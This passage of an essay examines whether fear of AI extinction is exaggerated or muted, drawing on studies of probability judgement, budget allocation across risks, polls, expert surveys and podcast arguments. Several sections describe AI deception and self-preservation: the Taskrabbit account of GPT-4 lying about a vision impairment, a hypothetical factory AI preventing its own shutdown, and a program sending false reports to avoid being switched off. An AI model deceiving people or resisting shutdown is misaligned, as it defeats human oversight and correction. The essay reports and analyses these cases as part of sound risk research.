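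People overlook possibilities that nobody mentions. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery, and estimated how often each was the cause. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to its last category, "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its categories, including ignition faults and mischief. These students should have raised "all other problems" to about 47% to account for the missing causes, but they only doubled it.

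Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Knowledge seems to help a little. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject adjusted more for missing branches, though still not enough. In a follow-up to the original study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. Similarly, someone who thinks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI may underestimate the risk from dangers nobody has yet imagined.

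Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Describing an event in more detail, or "unpacking" it, usually makes it seem more likely. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. One group at Stanford estimated the chances that a young woman with abdominal pain had gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy or something else, and gave "something else" 50%. A second group saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other illnesses. They gave those three and the remaining "something else" a total of 69%.

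In Tel Aviv, 52 doctors considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The average estimates added up to 164%. The doctors evidently gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the alternatives. But Canadian medical students considered only two possibilities, so they had no vague set of alternatives to neglect. Some estimated the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital and others his chance of dying there, and the averages added up to 99%.

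These results make it hard to know how to ask about extinction. A single question about extinction from any cause may produce too low an estimate, because people forget some of the causes, while separate questions about each cause may produce a total that is too high. Estimates also depend on how a questionnaire divides up the possibilities. Ding and Feldman (2025) tested this with 603 Americans in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* and mostly replicated the earlier findings, though the effects were weaker.

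Unpacking can also backfire if each route comes with a number. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants also saw how the 58% was divided among seven kinds of flea, with 8% for one of them, for example. Across a series of experiments, people thought an outcome less likely when they also saw the smaller probabilities that made up the total. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people combine the information in a way closer to averaging than to adding. A government report that lists ten routes to extinction at 1% each might therefore leave readers thinking the total risk is nearer 1% than 9.6%.

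Adding up one person's estimates of several risks can also compound her bias. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that forecasters who expect more danger from AI also tend to expect more from catastrophes that seem unrelated to it. If a forecaster is too pessimistic in general, the sum of ten of her estimates includes that pessimism ten times.

### Steps to doom and reasons for safety

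The conjunction fallacy mainly affects arguments that list the steps to a catastrophe. Suppose someone argues that AI will become more capable than people, acquire goals its makers didn't intend, escape their control, seize power and kill everyone. The causal links make the story easy to believe, so listeners should estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and multiply the results.

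But multiplying can also make the risk look too small. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that has already escaped and seized power is much more likely to be able to kill everyone than an AI we know nothing about. A sceptic who forgets this can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into more steps, since ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. The product also covers only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so if there are others, the total risk is higher.

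Arguments that list reasons for safety are more vulnerable to undercounting. Someone might argue that a pandemic would spare remote islands, that a nuclear war would leave survivors in the southern hemisphere, and that engineers could switch off a dangerous AI. Each reason addresses only one route to catastrophe. Even if ten such reasons are independent and each 99% reliable, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails, and the list doesn't cover routes its author didn't consider.

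If three independent safeguards against the same disaster each have a 10% chance of failing, and all three must fail for the disaster to happen, its probability is only 0.1%. People who overestimate the chance of a whole sequence of failures would be too pessimistic about such a disaster, unless the safeguards are likely to fail together.

### How to divide a budget

People often compare preventing extinction with other causes, as in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. But a government that decides to spend money on preventing extinction must also divide that money among the risks. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide it under simple assumptions and tested whether people divide it that way.

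For each risk, let s be the chance of surviving it if we spend nothing, a the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and v the share of the budget we spend on it. Our chance of surviving the risk is then s + a·v. If the risks are independent, the aim is to maximise the chance of surviving all of them:

(s₁ + a₁·v₁) × (s₂ + a₂·v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙ·vₙ)

Because we multiply these chances, a small improvement to a low one can help more than a large improvement to a high one. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% of 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives 3.2% (4% of 80%). The smaller improvement helps more because it multiplies our overall chance by 2.25, while the larger one doubles it.

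Elga and colleagues show that the best allocation depends on the ratio s/a. A low ratio means that we will probably not survive the risk as things stand, that money would help a lot, or both. A little extra spending on a risk raises our overall chance of survival by a proportion equal to the extra share of the budget divided by (s/a + v), so the next pound should go where s/a + v is lowest. We therefore start with the risk with the lowest ratio. As we spend on it, this sum rises, and if it reaches the ratio of the next risk, we divide further spending equally between the two, and so on.

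In the end, each risk that receives money gets

v = 1/k + (average ratio − its own ratio)

where k is the number of risks that receive money and the average covers only those k risks.

Suppose three risks have survival chances of 20%, 60% and 90%, and spending the whole budget on one of them would add 40, 30 or 8 percentage points respectively. The ratios of survival chance to possible gain are then 0.5, 2 and 11.25. Spending everything on the first risk raises its ratio only to 1.5, which is still below 2, so the other two should get nothing.

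| Spending | First risk | Second risk | Third risk | Surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 60% | 90% | 11% |
| All on the first | 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| All on the second | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| All on the third | 20% | 60% | 98% | 12% |
| Even split | 33% | 70% | 93% | 22% |

An even split looks prudent, but it gives up a third of the chance of survival that the best allocation would achieve.

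The third risk also shows how pessimism can weaken the case for reducing a risk. Spending the whole budget on it adds 8 points to our chance of surviving that risk but only about 1 point to our chance of surviving all three, because one of the other two will probably kill us anyway. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports a related argument by David Thorstad, that people who become more pessimistic about existential risk should become less enthusiastic about reducing it.

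The same applies over time. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, a civilisation that survives this one can expect to survive only about four more. With a 1% risk per century, the civilisation can expect about 99 more. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion if they think the danger is temporary, since surviving this century might then secure a long and safe future.

### What people do with the money

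In the first experiment, 783 Americans imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three risks. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much the money could reduce it, and tried to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each person completed six of 120 such problems.

The participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure that runs from 0 for spending everything on one risk to about 1.1 for an equal split, they averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations. Investors are known to do something similar when they divide their savings among whatever funds are listed. But some of this evenness may come from averaging. If half of the participants put everything on one risk and half on another, their average allocation would be an even split between the two, which none of them chose.

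Participants also gave too little money to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues estimated that participants gave the usefulness of money about 80% of the weight that best fitted the optimal allocations, but gave the starting chance of survival only about 27%. Participants hadn't just added the survival chances instead of multiplying them, because someone who did that would have put all the money where it raised the chance of survival by the most percentage points.

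Presenting the chances differently did not improve the allocations. In the first experiment, people had to convert the chance of a disaster into a chance of survival before they could work out the ratio, which may have been the problem. In a second experiment, 797 new participants saw the chances of *avoiding* each disaster. Another 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which conveys the same information as the ratio. The correlation between participants' allocations and the best allocations was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment.

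The multiplying numbers seem to have confused people. With them, 59% of participants failed a test of whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in each of the other versions. The researchers excluded everyone who failed, leaving 2,072 participants across both experiments. Their finding that average allocations didn't differ between versions is uninformative, because three shares of one budget always average a third. The correlations are better evidence that the reframing didn't help.

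Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication themselves. The idea sounds sensible, but Elga and colleagues haven't tested it. They also recommend repeating the experiments with policymakers.

The mistake may matter less in reality than in the experiments, which included many disasters that humanity would probably not survive. When a commenter on a forum post about the paper pointed this out, Elga agreed that the starting chances hardly matter if all the risks are close to zero. If the chance of surviving one risk is 90% and the chance of surviving another is 99%, raising the first chance slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80%, raising it is worth about 24% more.

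In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement, the worried group put the risk from AI at 20%, which corresponds to an 80% chance of survival. They should therefore give AI noticeable extra weight because it is so dangerous. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12%, so they can ignore the starting chances of survival and spend the money wherever it removes the most percentage points of risk.

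### When spreading the money is right

Even in this model, dividing the budget is sometimes best. If we have a 50% chance of surviving each of two risks, and the whole budget would add 40 percentage points to either, an even split gives a 49% chance of surviving both (70% of 70%). Spending everything on one gives 45% (90% of 50%). With two risks, we should divide the budget whenever their ratios differ by less than 1.

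The model also assumes that every pound does as much good as the last. In practice, the first few million pounds will probably pay for the best projects, and later spending will achieve less. Suppose that, in the earlier example, half the budget would achieve 90% of what the whole budget could for each risk. Dividing the money equally between the first two risks would then give a 44% chance of surviving all three, compared with 32% for spending everything on the first. Participants who spread their money may have expected diminishing returns from ordinary experience, although the instructions described a different situation.

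The risks may not be independent. A nuclear war might make an engineered pandemic more likely, while advanced AI might help us prevent one. Suppose two disasters would each kill everyone, and each has a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, we have a 25% chance of surviving, and eliminating one raises this to 50%. But if a world war would cause both and neither could happen without it, our chance of surviving is already 50%, and eliminating only one doesn't improve it because the other would still kill us. We should then spend the money on preventing the war or on preventing both disasters.

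## Whether fear of AI is exaggerated or muted

Two sides still disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe after eight weeks of organised argument, with one estimating 20% and the other 0.12%. How much of a budget for preventing extinction should go to AI depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. Each side can explain the other's estimate as bias. Films, imagination and company publicity may have frightened people about a remote danger, or money, optimism and the lack of any precedent may have kept them calm about a serious one. Both biases could exist, in different people or in the same person thinking about different dangers.

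### Opinion in late 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Philip Ball, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said on television that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

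Many Americans were already worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults, 53% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The figure was 27% in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Three weeks after Coxon resigned, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov found that 41% were concerned about technology of any kind ending the human race.

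| Poll | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% concerned |
| YouGov, undated | Any technology ending the human race | 41% concerned |

Public opinion is unlikely to have swung as much as these figures suggest, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the variation. AI is a technology, so it is inconsistent to worry more about AI ending the human race than about technology in general doing so. Yet in 2023, YouGov found 46% concerned about AI, compared with 41% in its survey about technology. The two surveys questioned different people at different times, but naming a specific danger may also have made it seem more real, as unpacking does.

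"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that it may or may not reflect how likely people think an outcome is. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of killing everyone might be very concerned, because 1% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. "Likely" isn't much clearer. The median American in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, which few people would call likely.

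The September news may have changed opinion less than the headlines suggested. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021 but the same as in 2023.

Overall concern about AI can hold steady while political groups diverge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both groups were living through the same improvements in AI, so either liberals overreacted,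 conservatives underreacted, or the two groups heard about different parts of the evidence.

Kestin and Soares cite an older set of expert estimates, from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The survey predates three years of rapid progress. Hubinger's and Hinton's statements are recent, but two people who chose to speak out don't show what most researchers think.

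### Skynet and the mole-rat

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that people probably worry too much about superintelligent AI because it makes such a good story. They borrow the term "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for the quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman. A similar problem occurs in conservation, where the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça compare the tiger to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the mole-rat to climate change, which people in rich countries experience mostly as bad weather.

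The psychologist Elke Weber has proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry" because they can pay attention to only so many things. If she is right, too much worry about Skynet does harm by leaving people with less worry for the climate.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish "intrinsic" causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, from "extrinsic" causes, which are anything else that changes how much we worry. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a Cordyceps fungus infects people and brings down civilisation, is an extrinsic cause of worry about such fungi. Evidence that a warmer climate was helping them infect mice would be an intrinsic cause. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but they think some of the increase in worry came from films.

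The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much. Agar and Vilaça say that they have not estimated how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate we can't tell how much worry it deserves. Suppose the right level is 8 out of 10, and people are at 5, with 3 points from evidence and 2 from films. They worry too little, even though films account for two-fifths of their worry. Agar and Vilaça allow that the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, which showed a sudden ice age that scientists don't expect, may have brought public concern about climate change closer to what the problem deserves.

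They also compare superintelligence to Halley's Comet. In 1910, people feared what would happen when the Earth passed through its tail, but there was less talk of this when the comet returned in 1986. They suggest that researchers may similarly discover that the laws of physics rule out superintelligence. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because human brains already show that physics permits human-level intelligence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the highest level possible.

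### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the crowding-out claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reports that some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, the catastrophic headlines should have made them less concerned about present harms.

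The headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less concerned about biased decisions and lost jobs. In every group, present harms remained the bigger worry, which is also evidence against the idea that extinction stories dominate how the public thinks about AI. A Quinnipiac poll points in a similar direction. In it, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

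The experiments are good evidence against a popular complaint, but they don't address part of Agar and Vilaça's argument. Agar and Vilaça were mainly concerned about climate change, whereas Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about other harms from AI. A few headlines are also much less exposure than decades of films. Survey respondents can say they are "very concerned" about any number of problems, but a parliament that spends a week debating superintelligence can't spend the same week on discrimination. Crowding out may therefore be more common where time or money is limited than in survey answers.

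For existential risk, a more worrying possibility is that fear of a violent AI takeover reduces concern about a gradual one. Researchers could test this with Hoes and Gilardi's method by showing some people headlines about a violent takeover, then asking everyone how concerned they are about a slow and permanent loss of human influence.

### Human drives in machines

In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience about a test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The model couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it went to the website Taskrabbit to hire a human. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. One of the programme's hosts called the story terrifying.

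Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) calls Harari's account of an Alignment Research Center test "wildly misleading", citing the center's transcripts. Gefter thinks such stories reveal more about people than about language models. She concludes that current AI systems show no sign of goals of their own or a will to survive, and that the stories are closer to marketing.

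Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human, could easily inflate fear of AI. Every highly intelligent creature we have met evolved, and evolution favours animals that try to stay alive and acquire resources. People may therefore assume that anything intelligent will want to survive and take charge, even though nobody has shown that these drives come with intelligence.

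However, the usual argument for the danger doesn't depend on the AI fearing death. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep a factory running at full output for a year. If someone switches the system off in March, output will fall. A system good at reaching its target might therefore find a way to prevent the shutdown, much as it would order spare parts before a machine broke. To do this, it would need a target and the ability to plan. Even if Gefter's conclusion about present systems was correct when she wrote it in April 2026, it wouldn't show that future systems will lack either one.

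Anthropomorphism can make people too calm about AI as well as too afraid of it. A chatbot that apologises, remembers a birthday and asks how the interview went seems kind, and we expect kind people to behave well when nobody is watching. That inference is fairly reliable for people, because someone who acts kindly for years usually is kind, but it is much less reliable for a system that a company has trained to sound pleasant.

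### Fear as publicity

Ball thinks AI companies have persuaded the public to see the danger on their terms. In his account, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things others can't understand, and drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Politicians and journalists have few resources for challenging scientists and technologists, so they assume the people who make AI must know best. Warning that AI could kill everyone therefore also promotes it as powerful. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

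Companies gain from seeming powerful, which is a good reason to trust their warnings less. How much less depends on how often people in the industry would give the same warnings if AI were safe. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and that insiders would warn the public 80% of the time if it were. If they would also warn 80% of the time if AI were safe, a warning shouldn't change your estimate. If they would warn only 40% of the time if it were safe, a warning should double the odds and raise your estimate to about 18%. Ball's argument therefore weakens warnings as evidence, but makes them worthless only if insiders would be just as likely to give them if AI were safe.

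The idea that these warnings are publicity is easier to believe of a chief executive than of Coxon, who gave up his job, or of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball himself notes that the warnings go back years and were the subject of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They would also be strange publicity, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Companies might still think the attention is worth it, particularly if they expect to afford rules that smaller rivals can't.

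### Predictions that failed

People have often been wrong about the end of the world, which is another reason to suspect that fear of AI is exaggerated. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming as earlier dangers that many people expected to destroy civilisation, though none has. It observes that people seem to look for technological apocalypses much more often than they occur.

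This record counts heavily against anyone who was sure of any of these disasters, but much less against people who thought them possible. Someone who gave each of five independent disasters a 10% chance would have put the chance of seeing none of them at 59% (0.9^5). The record therefore matches what that person would have predicted, and it gives little reason to reject an estimate like Hubinger's.

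The list also combines very different cases. Nuclear war and global warming could still do enormous damage, so it is too early to count either as a false alarm. Some predictions may have failed because people believed them and took precautions, just as a hotel may avoid a fire because an inspector's warning led it to install sprinklers. Still, the record shows that widespread fear is weak evidence of a coming disaster, because many people also feared earlier disasters that were predicted and did not occur.

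### Believing it and carrying on

Many people don't behave as if they were too afraid of AI, though that has been the suspicion so far. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

SmarterArticles describes a person who reads that AI might kill everyone within ten years and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. She isn't necessarily in denial. One email makes no measurable difference to the risk, so she can be terrified of AI and still use it without contradiction. Leaving AI off a list of the country's two biggest problems is harder to explain. Some voters may have said "likely" without meaning it, and some may have expected extinction in a thousand years. Others may have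 thought that politicians could do nothing about it, although most Americans in Coleman and colleagues' research believed that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction.

Pleasant experiences with AI may also make people less afraid of it, through the affect heuristic. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But if a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to, people would have years of good experiences whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

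### What developers have to lose

People who build AI know more about it than almost anyone else, and also have more reason to hope that it is safe. Motivated reasoning means looking harder for flaws in arguments one wants to reject than in those one wants to accept. An engineer whose salary, shares and friendships depend on an AI company might read ten papers on the risk, find a weakness in each of the seven alarming ones, and never check the other three for weaknesses. Her conclusion would be biased even if each criticism were correct.

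Sunk costs, which are costs that nobody can recover, add to the pressure. If an AI researcher spent ten years training for her career, those years are gone whatever she decides, so they shouldn't affect what she does next. But it is less painful for her to conclude that the danger is manageable than to accept that her work is endangering everyone and that she therefore spent those years badly.

Optimism can have the same effect on a whole industry. Suppose five companies are building advanced AI, and the staff of each believe that their own company is safer than the average of the five, which can't be true of them all. If each group then concludes that it should build the technology before a more reckless rival does, all five will hurry and blame one another for the race. A researcher could look for this error without knowing the true risk by asking employees at every company how its safety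 compares with that of the others.

There is little direct evidence that developers play down the danger. YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. But many people in the industry have never worked on AI, so this is only a rough test of developers' views. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coxon wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right, their belief isn't muted, and any distortion would be in what they think they should do about it. One theory of this kind is that people welcome AI successors because doing so makes their work easier to live with.

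Surveys of AI researchers could also give a misleading figure without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose half of a group of 100 computer science graduates put the risk at 20% and half at 2%, for an average of 11%. If 40 of the worried ones refused to build AI and went into safety research, the 60 left to build AI would average 5% and the safety researchers 20%, even though nobody had changed their mind. Quoting only the developers would make the risk look lower than the graduates as a whole think it is, and quoting only the safety researchers would make it look higher.

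Kestin and Soares write that researchers' estimates might be too low because of this kind of career selection, and because researchers might think the technical problems are easier to solve than they are. They add that the estimates could instead be too high, since people who understand the technical difficulties may be more worried by them.

### Experts and the public

If knowledge corrects the public's fears of AI, or if self-interest dulls experts' fears, the two groups should judge its risks differently. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also from Germany. Each participant saw 15 short statements, chosen at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". They rated each statement for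 likelihood, personal risk, benefit, and how good or bad the development would be.

The researchers converted the six-point scales to scores from −100% to +100%. These scores are not probabilities. A likelihood score of −20%, for example, is the third-lowest of the six points, just on the unlikely side of the middle.

| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% |
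| considers humans as a threat | −46.7% | −11.6% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2% | +18.1% |
| improves our health | +69.3% | +19.7% |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25.2% | +12.7% |

*Average likelihood scores from Brauner and colleagues.*

The experts expected more from AI in general but thought a catastrophe was much less likely. The gap alone can't show which group is biased, as with the 2024 survey of US voters and experts. Even if the ten years passed without AI destroying humanity, that would be consistent with either group's answer.

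Other results in the study give each side some support. People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit. This correlation was much stronger in the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30), so the public may rely more on the affect heuristic. But the correlation across statements, rather than across people, was almost the same in both groups.

The experts' answers look a little like wishful thinking. Experts who viewed the developments more positively also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of 0.39. Among the public there was almost no link (0.04). However, an expert who thinks AI is very capable might reasonably expect it both to do more and to do more good.

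The expert sample was also weaker than the label suggests. The researchers recruited it through their own contacts and by emailing people who had published in the field. Of the 119 experts, 62 described their knowledge of AI as basic or said only that they were well informed. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 of them would have rated the one about destroying humanity. The public's scores were closer to the middle on most statements, which may reflect uncertainty as much as belief. This could explain part of the gap over destroying humanity, but it is unlikely to explain the disagreement about control, where the two groups' scores fell on opposite sides of zero.

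Members of the public rated how bad each outcome would be, and on average they scored AI destroying humanity (−43.4%) about the same as AI leading to personal loneliness (−43.5%). They rated AI supervising their private lives as worse (−50.6%) and criminals misusing AI as worse still (−66.1%). Few of them are likely to believe that loneliness is as bad as everyone dying. They may have been rating how bad the statement made them feel, or they may not have taken the destruction of humanity seriously enough to give it the lowest score. Either way, a high rating for the likelihood of extinction in the same survey may not reflect a considered belief.

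### An evening at Harvard

At the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that systems trained on human writing might better understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

The audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

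The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Newcomers also became much more confident after about an hour, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

People who think fear of AI is exaggerated can see this as a skilled speaker frightening an audience that knew too little to resist, while those who think it is muted can say the newcomers sensibly updated on arguments they had never heard. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were no less worried than those who knew little, which is some evidence against the idea that fear comes from ignorance. But sceptics who knew the subject well may have chosen not to attend. About half of the 180 people there completed both surveys, and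 some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

A second event, at which an equally good speaker argued that AI is safe, could help to separate the two interpretations. If newcomers lowered their estimates by as much as the Harvard newcomers raised theirs, the size of the change would reflect how persuadable they were. If they lowered their estimates much less, the worried side's arguments would seem to have some advantage, though it could still be vividness rather than truth.

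### What speakers disagree about

If worried and unworried people differed mainly in their values, calling either group biased would be a mistake. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including arguments by people who had never met, and looked for the premises that conflicted.

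Basic disagreements are those that would remain even if the others were settled. Of these, 40.1% were about causes, 25.7% were forecasts, and only 11.1% were about values. Facts about the present made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the basic disagreements. This agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's much smaller study of 22 people, in which the two sides disagreed about how AI would develop.

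The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people from bad ones, rather like a spam filter. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it modified itself.

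Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying dispute across all the speakers as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, and some argue that it won't have dangerous drives because it didn't evolve. Pessimists see it as a process with abilities and failures that its makers can't fully foresee.

The method is limited because podcast guests are not typical of experts, let alone the public, and what they said may differ from what motivated them. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer these from the rest of the argument. But when two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, neither had reservations about 196 of them.

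If the finding holds up, somebody is wrong about how AI works or what it will do, and evidence could in principle show who. Bias is then a possible explanation for the disagreement, which it wouldn't be if the sides simply wanted different things, but people can also reason well from incomplete evidence and still reach different answers. Koçak and colleagues worry that evidence could no longer settle the dispute if opinions about AI become part of people's political identity. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that this may already be happening in the United States.

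### Accusations that always fit

Whatever people say about AI, someone who has already decided which way they are biased can explain it.

| What happens | If you think fear is exaggerated | If you think fear is muted |
|---|---|---|
| A developer warns of extinction | It's publicity | The danger is so clear that even insiders admit it |
| A developer says the risk is small | Experts know best | They are protecting their careers |
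| The public is alarmed | They have seen too many films | They have no shares to protect |
| The public carries on as normal | They don't really believe it | They are in denial |

Each of these explanations is sometimes true, which makes the accusations hard to answer. But a theory that could explain a warning and a reassurance equally well gets no support from either. To test these explanations, people have to say in advance what they expect to see.

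Agar and Vilaça's theory predicts that extrinsic causes change people's estimates of the risk. Researchers could test this by showing one group a film about a robot uprising, another the results of a real safety test, and a third an unrelated film. If the uprising film raised estimates as much as the test results did, and the increase lasted for weeks, vividness would be a good explanation for at least part of the public's fear. If the film had little effect and the test results had a large one, that would be evidence against the theory.

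Researchers could test whether anthropomorphism affects fear of AI by describing the same system's behaviour in two ways. One group would read that an AI "wanted to survive and tricked its owners", and another that a program "selected actions that prevented its shutdown, including sending false reports". If the first group rated the system as much more dangerous, the human language would be increasing their fear. Anthropomorphism would be muting fear if the first group rated the system as less dangerous, perhaps because wanting to survive made it seem like someone they could reason with.

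The best evidence about developers would come from asking the same people anonymously for their estimates of the risk before they joined an AI company, while they worked there, and after they had left and sold their shares. Estimates that fell after people joined and rose again after they left would suggest motivated reasoning, particularly if colleagues in other jobs, who had seen the same evidence, didn't change theirs. If Ball's theory is right, insiders' public warnings will be more alarming than their anonymous answers. If the anonymous answers were just as alarming, the warnings would at least be sincere.

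All of these tests are about people, so even a clear result would not show how large the risk is. The dispute over design and emergence can be tested on AI itself. Before a company tests a new model, its developers could write down what they expect it to be able to do and how they expect it to misbehave. If they were nearly always right, even as models became much more capable, the case for the optimists' belief that people can foresee and control what they build would be much stronger. If dangerous behaviour kept surprising them, that would support the pessimists' account.

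## When the label is warranted despite the bias

Suppose researchers ran these experiments and found that films had done more than evidence to make people afraid of AI. At most, this would be a reason to give those people's opinions less weight. It wouldn't show that AI isn't an existential risk, because frightened people are sometimes right about the danger.

Philosophers call an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining what caused it a debunking argument. For any risk X, the argument would go roughly like this:

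1. People call X existential because they are afraid of it.
2. Whether people are afraid of X has nothing to do with whether it is existential.
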